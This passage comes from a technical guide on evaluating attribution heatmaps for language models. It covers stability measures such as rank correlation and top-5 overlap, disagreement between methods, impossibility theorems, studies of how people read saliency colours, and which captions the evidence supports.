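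6. If the sizes of the scores matter, use them to predict the effect of removing a few groups of tokens, then remove the groups and compare. MAS gives a rougher check of the same kind.
7. For any method new to a model, randomise the upper layers once and confirm that the map changes.
8. Repeat the tests on at least several dozen prompts and report the average difference from the random maps, with a margin of error. With 48 prompts, a success rate of 87.5% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 94%.

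## Testing whether a heatmap is stable

A heatmap is stable if it changes little when the prompt, the settings or the model change in ways that should not matter. Testing this needs no planted facts or known answers: make the map twice with one thing changed, and compare. What a difference means depends on what changed:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different map may mean |
|---|---|---|
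| Random seed | Prompt, model, method | The method is noisy |
| Wording | Model, method, meaning of the prompt | The method is unreliable, or the model handled the new wording differently |
| Method | Prompt, model | One map is wrong, or the methods define a contribution differently |
| Model, replaced by a retrained copy | Prompt, method | The method is unreliable, or the two copies work differently |

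### Comparing two maps

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n tokens by score in each map, let dᵢ be the difference between token i's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the tokens in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The other common measure is top-5 overlap, the share of the five highest-scoring tokens that the two maps have in common.

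Rank correlation can mislead because it gives faint tokens as much weight as bright ones. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, two with high scores and eight with scores near zero. If a second run keeps the top two in place but reverses the order of the other eight, the correlation is −0.02, although the two maps look the same. In a prompt of 100 tokens, swapping the 1st and 11th tokens leaves the correlation at 0.999, although the highest-scoring token has changed. It is best to report both rank correlation and top-5 overlap. Top-5 overlap also depends on prompt length, since two random maps share on average half of their top five tokens in a ten-token prompt but almost none in a long one.

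Results on either stability measure are useful only for methods that have already done better than chance on a faithfulness test. A map that always colours the first word red and fades steadily towards the end is perfectly stable, but it gives no information about the model.

### Repeating the run

One test of stability is to make the heatmap twice for the same prompt, changing only the random seed. The model's response is the same both times, so any difference between the maps is an error of the method. This test is necessary for removal methods that sample, such as LIME. Gradient and tracing methods usually have no random steps, so they pass automatically.

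In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show how to measure sampling noise separately from the effect of retraining. They trained a small neural network on a table of tumour measurements and ran KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, 20 times on the same network. Each run used a different random set of 50 background examples to stand in for missing values. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 11% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. With 200 background examples, the share fell to 4%. When they compared 20 retrained networks instead, the share was 87%, so most of the instability came from retraining rather than sampling.

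The number of samples or integration steps affects only how accurately the map is computed, so one can raise it until the map stops changing. But changing the reference input changes what the map measures, so two maps made with different references may differ and both be right.

### Rewording the prompt

A paraphrase test changes some words while keeping the meaning, then compares the scores of matching words or sentences in the two versions. A changed map doesn't prove that the method is unfaithful, because the model may have reached its answer differently on the new text, and in that case a faithful map has to change too.

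Many studies try to exclude this possibility by keeping only cases where the model's answer stays the same. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that this is a very weak check, because a model compresses a complicated calculation into a few possible answers. A classifier can label two versions of a review negative for different reasons. Comparing the full output probabilities is stricter, since a label's probability can fall from 95% to 55% without changing the answer. But a model can also reach identical probabilities through different calculations.

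A better check is to measure whether the effect of removing the text has changed along with its score. Suppose we reword a landlord's letter and look at one sentence, using the log-probability of the answer as the target (all numbers invented):

| Case | Effect of removal, original | Effect of removal, reworded | Score, original | Score, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map is unreliable | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
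| The model relies on the sentence less | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| The map misses the change | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The bottom map is the most stable of the three, but it is wrong about the reworded letter. This check is circular if the scores come from removing one sentence at a time. Removing groups of sentences instead avoids that problem and also detects facts stated twice.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added an irrelevant token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. It used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. The index averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all of which have since been replaced. Two sets of five tokens have an index of 0.43 if they share three tokens and 0.67 if they share four. So adding one irrelevant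 token changed a good part of the map, but ten prompts are too few to rank the models. Repeating the run on the unchanged prompt would show how much of the difference is noise.

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three small classifiers from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on film reviews. They gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a dictionary synonym, and estimated Shapley values before and after the replacements. Their stability score fell in all 12 comparisons. For BERT on one test set, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095 (p = 0.021).

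However, this score is the average cosine similarity (1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) between the maps of different sentences with the same label, not between the maps of a sentence and its paraphrase. "A brilliant film" and "I laughed all the way home" are both positive, but there is no reason for their maps to match word by word, which probably explains why the scores were so low to begin with. Maps of different reviews became slightly less alike after the synonym swaps, which is weak evidence about whether any one map is stable. Sakib and colleagues also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust, but its scores fell by 13% to 23%, compared with 9% to 14% for the other two models. Its absolute falls were tiny only because its scores started below 0.02.

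### Repeated text and the RISE method

Long prompts often repeat themselves, for example when a search tool retrieves overlapping passages. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method for this case called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), unrelated to the RISE score. It divides the prompt into units, such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or the question, and gives unit Cᵢ the score

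RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ, where Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

Here T is the model's output and I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing Cᵢ changes the predicted output, on average, for someone who already knows the other units. It is zero when Cᵢ adds nothing new.

In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, person A tells you to turn left, person B repeats it, person C says to turn right, and you turn left. The researchers want A to get the credit and B to get almost none. But the formula gives both a score of zero because each is redundant given the other, which the researchers prove for exact duplicates. Removing one sentence at a time has the same weakness.

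The result for duplicates also contradicts the main stability claim made for the method, that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of all the original units unchanged. If a prompt has one informative passage and we add a copy of it, the passage should keep its score because the copy is redundant, but its score drops to zero. The claim can hold for redundant text that doesn't replace what an original unit contributes, such as an irrelevant remark, but not for the duplicates that the method is meant to handle.

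The experiments used GPT-2 and questions about short passages. Sengupta and colleagues duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of each prompt and counted only cases where the model's output stayed the same:

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap | Splitting of credit between duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Removing units | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
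| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE had the least stable rankings, although Sengupta and colleagues call it significantly more stable than removal methods in their abstract. They argue that RISE moves credit away from duplicates on purpose, which changes the ranking. That could explain part of the gap, but attention split credit between duplicates less than RISE did, and its ranking was still much more stable. In a separate breakdown, RISE's rank correlations were 0.74 under duplication, 0.69 under paraphrase and 0.72 under reordering, and the paper doesn't reconcile these with the 0.31. In another test, on 30 examples, RISE and removing one unit at a time got identical results to every reported digit, so the two methods probably ranked the units the same way in that test. Until someone resolves these conflicts, there is no good reason to prefer RISE to removing duplicates from the prompt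 before making the map.

### Changing the method

People who use several methods on the same prediction often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between methods. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw scores, since methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

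Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them look only at the top k features:

- **Feature agreement** is the share that appear in both top-k lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts only those that also have the same position in both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts only those that also have the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

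The other two are rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of all pairs of features that both maps put in the same order. Suppose one map's top three are "little", "positive" and "very", and another's are "little", "very" and "film". Feature agreement is 2/3 because the maps share two of their top three words, but rank agreement is 1/3 because only "little" has the same rank in both.

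One study compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on a recurrent network that sorts news items by topic. With k = 11, a quarter of the average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a very strict measure, and two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02 on it, compared with 0.25 on feature agreement. Feature agreement between plain gradients and input times gradient was 0.61, well above chance. Rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. The methods therefore agreed a fair amount about which words mattered, but not enough for a reader to trust the exact order.

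Agreement also varied greatly with the unit being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. These are different pairs of methods, so the unit may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to check whether two heatmaps of a prompt agree by sentence before worrying that they disagree by token.

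Disagreement can be just as strong in language models. Sengupta and colleagues give the scores of two methods for one prompt:

| Unit | RISE-Lite (a simplified RISE) | Removing units |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Passage 1 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Passage 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Passage 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Question | about 0 | 0.92 |

The rank correlation is about −0.2. Removal assigns nearly all the attribution to the question because the model can't answer a question it hasn't seen. This result is true but uninteresting, and keeping the question in place during removal would avoid it. RISE-Lite's score of zero for the question is harder to defend, since the passages alone rarely reveal what is being asked.

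*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements between heatmaps to choices hidden inside the methods, and argues that the question of which map is correct is usually ill-posed. This is right when the methods measure different things. But methods that estimate the same quantity, such as KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values, should agree, and if they don't, one has an error. And for a specific use, such as deciding which paragraph to cut, a faithfulness test can help settle which map is better. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, however, participants in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

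Agreement between methods does not prove that a heatmap is faithful either. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on a table of criminal records, the two pairs of methods that agreed most consistently were plain gradients with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with integrated gradients. The methods in each pair use nearly the same calculation, so they can share the same faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree on them, which makes agreement partly a product of training. Developers can also train a model to produce misleading heatmaps while barely changing its predictions.

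### Retraining the model

Two copies of a model can learn different ways to do the same task. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that classifiers trained on the same news articles with different random choices were about equally accurate, but could have different maps for texts on which they gave the same answer. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) sets out a careful procedure for testing this:

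1. Fine-tune 200 copies of a model, changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer.
2. Keep the copies whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly.
3. Keep the test texts to which all these copies give the same label.
4. Make a map for each copy with layer-wise relevance propagation, and compare.

This method has no random steps, so any difference between the maps comes from the models. Five or ten copies are enough for a first look. Removing a few words from the input and measuring the effect on each copy shows whether the copies really rely on different words.

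For the same reason, similar maps across different models are not always a good sign. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that its method gave much the same top tokens for Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, while those from integrated gradients varied more, and counts this in its method's favour. The comparison covers only two sentences, and two models from different companies may well rely on different words.

Caraker and colleagues argue that some instability of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

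- **Faithful:** it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model trained for the task.
- **Complete:** it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores summing to the change in the target.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j matters more in one trained model, f, and k matters more in another, f′. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j above k for f′ too. But k matters more in f′, so the ranking isn't faithful to f′. A ranking therefore can't be complete, stable and faithful at once.

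The argument rests on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by imagining two features, j and k, that are interchangeable in the data, such as two measurements of the same thing. If a trained model relies mostly on j, swapping the roles of j and k gives an equally accurate model that relies mostly on k. A training procedure with no built-in preference between the features is equally likely to produce either model.

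Correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that they will change order when the model is retrained, although the paper's abstract suggests it does. In the tumour data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a set of real loan records, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

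The theorem also doesn't show that a map of a single model is wrong. If f relies on income and f′ on debt, their rankings can differ and each be faithful to its own model, but one strict ranking can't describe both. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This suits claims about what models trained on certain data tend to learn, but explaining why one deployed model gave a wrong answer requires that model's own map.

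It is unclear how far any of this applies to words in a prompt. The theorem is about fixed columns in a table, and neighbouring words are rarely interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues tried a small experiment with DistilBERT, scoring each token by the average attention it receives. They compared the order of neighbouring tokens, such as "not" and "bad", across different versions of the model:

| Versions compared | Pairs that changed order more than 10% of the time | Average rank correlation |
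|---|---|---|
| 10 copies with random noise added to the attention weights | 88% | 0.64 |
| 5 fine-tuned copies, one pass through the data | 14.5% | 0.96 |
| 5 fine-tuned copies, three passes | 14.5% | 0.97 |

The 88% is not a realistic estimate for retraining. The noise was around 20 times as large as the weight changes from fine-tuning, and may simply have damaged the model. The 14.5% is more relevant, but with five copies, one dissenting copy is enough to push a pair over the 10% threshold. The rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 suggest that the maps hardly changed overall. Fine-tuned copies also share their original training, so they probably resemble each other more than models trained separately from the start. Caraker and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that the theorem doesn't cover it, since attention weights don't behave like the importance scores it assumes.

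## What a heatmap does and does not show about a model's reasoning

A heatmap that has passed tests of faithfulness and stability still supports only some of the conclusions people draw from it. In the contrastive map of "The film offers very little positive. Sentiment:", the answer was "negative", "little" scored 1.6 and "positive" scored −0.7. A reader might conclude any of the following:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
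|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Little" affected the answer. | Remove or replace "little" and measure the change, with the same done to other words for comparison |
| Direction | Replacing "little" with "some" would make "negative" less likely. | Make that replacement and run the model |
| Reasoning | The model took "very little" as reversing "positive". | Run many prompts designed to tell this apart from other explanations, or intervene on the model's internal numbers |

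A tested heatmap is good evidence that the highlighted text affects the model's output. It is weaker evidence than it looks of whether that text makes the output more or less likely, and it gives almost no evidence of how the model reasons.

### Two models with the same heatmap

A score per word can't show how a model combined the words. Suppose two models both favour "negative" for the film review, and we measure the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive" with different phrases blanked (the numbers are invented, and leave out the 0.1 from "Sentiment:"):

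| Phrases kept | Model that adds | Model that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "very little" | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| "positive" | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Shapley value of "very little" | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value of "positive" | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Two models can produce identical heatmaps even though they combine phrases differently. One model gives each phrase a fixed weight and adds the weights. In the other, "very little" has little effect alone but turns a strongly favourable word into an unfavourable phrase. It contributes 0.5 if it is added before "positive" and 3.1 if it is added afterwards, and the heatmap shows the average, 1.8.

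The four measurements do distinguish the models. Subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect gives 1.1 − (1.8 − 0.7) = 0 for the adding model and 1.1 − (0.5 − 2.0) = 2.6 for the reversing model. A new prompt, such as "The film offers very little tedium", would also distinguish them. The adding model adds the negative effects of "very little" and "tedium" and answers "negative", while the reversing model should answer "positive".

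If a real model got dozens of such phrases right, we could fairly conclude that it usually reverses the sentiment of whatever follows "very little", but this would only describe its behaviour. Finding out where and how the reversal happens takes experiments inside the network, such as activation patching.

### Why a positive score doesn't mean "more would raise the output"

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the reference input, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1. Any method with the completeness property must therefore give x, the only input, a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1. Raising x to 1.1 would raise f to 1.1 but lower g to 0.88. The score measures the total change in output from the reference to the actual input, so it doesn't show that g peaks at x = 0.75 and is falling by x = 1.

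*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, have both properties.

In their set-up, a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of what happens when one input varies by up to δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem makes two assumptions:

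1. The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range being asked about.
2. The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which includes every function that behaves in one of the two ways within the range and consists of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The proof fixes the model's behaviour within the range, then adjusts the function between that range and the reference so that the total change equals any number we choose. A model whose output rises within the range can therefore have exactly the same score as one whose output falls, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

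"No better than guessing" has a precise meaning here. Let specificity be the user's chance of recognising a rising model, taking the rising model on which the user does worst, and let sensitivity be the same for falling models. For any rule the user might follow,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives 0 + 1, so both reach the limit without using the scores. This worst-case result rules out any guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but it doesn't mean that the sign of a score misleads half the time in practice.

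For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score contradicts the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, and found SHAP and integrated gradients close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but not on the images. None of the experiments used text, so it is unclear how often the problem affects prompts.

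The theorem doesn't cover every question. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, although integrated gradients and SHAP can still fail. This doesn't help much with text, because changing "little" to "some" is a jump between two embeddings. The theorem also doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, because they aren't complete, or a Shapley value used to predict what happens when part of the input returns to the reference, such as when a word is blanked. That prediction can still fail, as it does when a fact is stated twice.

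Users can avoid this problem by making the change and running the model again. When they don't know which change matters, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing random values within the range. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any sizeable effect must extend over part of the range. If that part is a tenth of the range, each random test has a 10% chance of landing there, and 22 tests will find the effect 90% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs, and one of their examples, with ten inputs, takes about 20,000 runs.

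Questions about a prompt are usually much narrower, such as whether using the word "some" would change the answer. One can test that without a heatmap by running the edited prompt. But a long prompt allows thousands of possible edits, and a heatmap helps in choosing which to try.

### Using a heatmap to debug a prompt

Tenney and colleagues built the tool Sequence Salience for this kind of work. The user selects part of the model's output and sees a gradient heatmap of everything before it. The user can then edit the prompt to get a new output and heatmap. Tenney and colleagues say that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and offer them as a guide to where to look. Their three case studies use Gemma, a family of small open models from Google.

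In one case, a developer has written a prompt that recommends dishes, with three worked examples. A user who can't eat eggs asks about quiche, and the model notes the eggs but says the dish is worth trying. The developer selects that recommendation, and the heatmap highlights a line from an example about onion soup, saying that the soup contains onions and the customer dislikes them. That line is correct, but the next one says "You have to try it", apparently a copying mistake. The developer corrects it and runs the prompt again. The strongest colour was on the line before the mistake, so the developer had to read the neighbouring text to find it.

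The developer then adds two principles to the prompt, including one that the recommendation should be clear about dietary restrictions. The answer changes to "Not suitable for you", and the new map highlights that principle and the model's own analysis of the dish about equally. The changed answer is evidence that the edit worked, and the map is some evidence that this principle was the reason. Because the developer added both principles at once, the proper check would be to remove one at a time.

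Judging a prompt edit by its heatmap can make a failed edit look successful. In one case, a model sets up a school mathematics problem with the right numbers but gets the calculation wrong, and the heatmap is spread evenly over earlier answers in the prompt. The developer suspects that the calculation notes in the worked examples are distracting the model, and deletes them. The new heatmap is much more focused on the numbers that matter, but the answer is still wrong.

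These are illustrations by the people who made the tool, and nobody compared them with a developer who simply reread the prompt. The onion soup mistake might have been just as easy to find that way. But the working method is sound, and it doesn't depend on the map being right:

1. Use the map to form a specific hypothesis, such as "the onion soup example is causing the bad recommendation".
2. Write down what should happen if the hypothesis is true.
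3. Make one edit, and generate new answers instead of scoring the old one.
4. Make a similar edit to a part of the prompt that the map left white, and compare.

If editing the highlighted text changes the model's answer as often as editing other text does, the highlighted text mattered no more than the other text. If editing the highlighted text doesn't change the answer, the heatmap may be wrong, or the prompt may contain the same information elsewhere.

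### How people read the colours

People can misread even a correct heatmap. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 short review sentences to each of 50 online workers. They coloured the words at random and asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?" The colour already gave the answer, and it had by far the largest influence on the ratings. But people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, and rated words in longer sentences as less important. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colour justified, as if they were partly reporting what they would have relied on. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was hard to see why a full stop would matter.

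The effect of word length appeared again with 25 German speakers and in a third study that used colours from integrated gradients. Bar charts removed it, probably because long words no longer had larger patches of colour. A list of words with bars beside them is less attractive than a coloured prompt, but it is safer for comparing particular words.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. A strongly coloured word made an unrelated neighbour seem less important, but in a common phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. The exact pattern differed between random colours and Shapley values, so it would be hard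 to correct for. Colouring "very little" as one phrase avoids the problem for those two words.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their 32 students studied examples of a classifier's decisions and predicted its output on new cases. They then saw explanations of the examples and predicted again. In another version, they predicted what the model would do after an edit to the input. LIME's explanations, which listed five features with their weights, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on a table of census records. On film reviews, accuracy started at about 63% and rose by only 1 point, but the margin of error was nearly 10 points either way, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them with edited inputs.

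All three studies predate today's language models or used much smaller ones, though the findings about perception have probably aged less because they concern human readers. More recently, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people heatmaps over line graphs and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The researchers had set the AI's rule themselves, so they could make heatmaps that overlapped the right region by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did well. Some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so accurate predictions don't prove that someone understands a model.

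Line graphs differ from prompts, and there is still little evidence on text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two studies in which an AI helped people judge texts. It reports that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about which texts were deceptive, but helped little with sentiment, where they added almost nothing people couldn't see for themselves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that tests with experts doing their real work are still rare. It is therefore an open question whether heatmaps make people better at predicting what current language models will do.

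### Heatmaps of written reasoning

A reader can use a heatmap to check only part of the reasoning a model writes out. The map can show which pieces of text depended on which others, but not the calculation in the model's layers that links them. Suppose the model answers the earlier question about a 9:40 pm train by writing "Add 12 to 9, which gives 21:40" and then "21:40". A map might correctly show that the final answer depended on "21:40" in the reasoning, and that this depended on "9:40" and "pm". It would look the same whether the model had added 12 or had simply learned that 9:40 pm is 21:40 and wrote the sum because explanations usually include one.

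Editing the reasoning directly tests whether the answer depends on it. If we change "21:40" in the reasoning to "22:40" and the model then answers "22:40", the answer depends on the written figure. If it still answers "21:40", the model can get the answer without that figure. Neither result shows how the model first arrived at "21:40".

A map is more useful for finding what the reasoning leaves out. For example, the prompt might also contain a colleague's guess, "I think it's 21:40", which the reasoning never mentions. If the map highlights the guess, and changing it to "20:40" changes the answers the model then generates, the reasoning omitted something that influenced the result. If the map leaves the guess white, that is much weaker evidence that it had no influence, because the departure time leads to the same answer and leave-one-out removal can miss information that the prompt gives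 twice.

Written reasoning can also be helpful without describing the computation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked GPT-5 mini to predict how three small open models would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to a first. They then added an explanation of the first answer and measured the improvement, averaged here over the three models:

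| Explanation added | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 13.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Highest-scoring word or short span | −0.3 |

Reasoning helped most, but most of its value seems to come from working through the passage, which helps in predicting any competent reader. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions the office in the second question. The remaining 5.8 points may reflect something specific to Llama, but Hong and Roth used a language model as the judge, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such judges can bypass the explanation.

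The same results support showing people sentences rather than single words, at least for questions about a passage. A removal method produced the scores in both cases, but a single word gave the judge too little context to use.

Some highlights are part of the model's own output rather than an attribution heatmap, so they need the same checks as its reasoning. In *HoT* (2025), the model marks the facts in the question that it presents as support for its answer. Another language model gave high confidence ratings to 79% of the marks in correct answers and 73% of those in wrong ones, a difference so small that the marks would hardly help a reader spot a wrong answer.

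### What to write under a heatmap

The safest captions name the comparison that someone actually made. "Contributed" is acceptable if the caption also gives the target, the method and the reference input. "Would have" needs a run of the edited prompt, and "because" needs evidence beyond the map. The wordings below assume that the map has passed the checks on faithfulness (the results are invented):

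| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| A contrastive map | "By this method, 'little' contributed more than any other word to the preference for 'negative' over 'positive'." | "The model chose 'negative' because it understood 'little'." |
| 100 new answers with "little" and 100 with "some" | "Replacing 'little' with 'some' reduced 'negative' answers from 74 to 31." | "Any milder word would have changed the answer." |
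| A leave-one-out score near zero for "film" | "Removing 'film' alone made almost no difference." | "The model ignored 'film'." |
| 60 phrases of the form "very little …" | "The model reversed the sentiment of the next word in 55 of 60 phrases." | "The model understands negation." |
| A map of the reasoning, and an edit to it | "The final answer followed the time written in the reasoning, even when we changed it." | "The model calculated the time in the way it described." |
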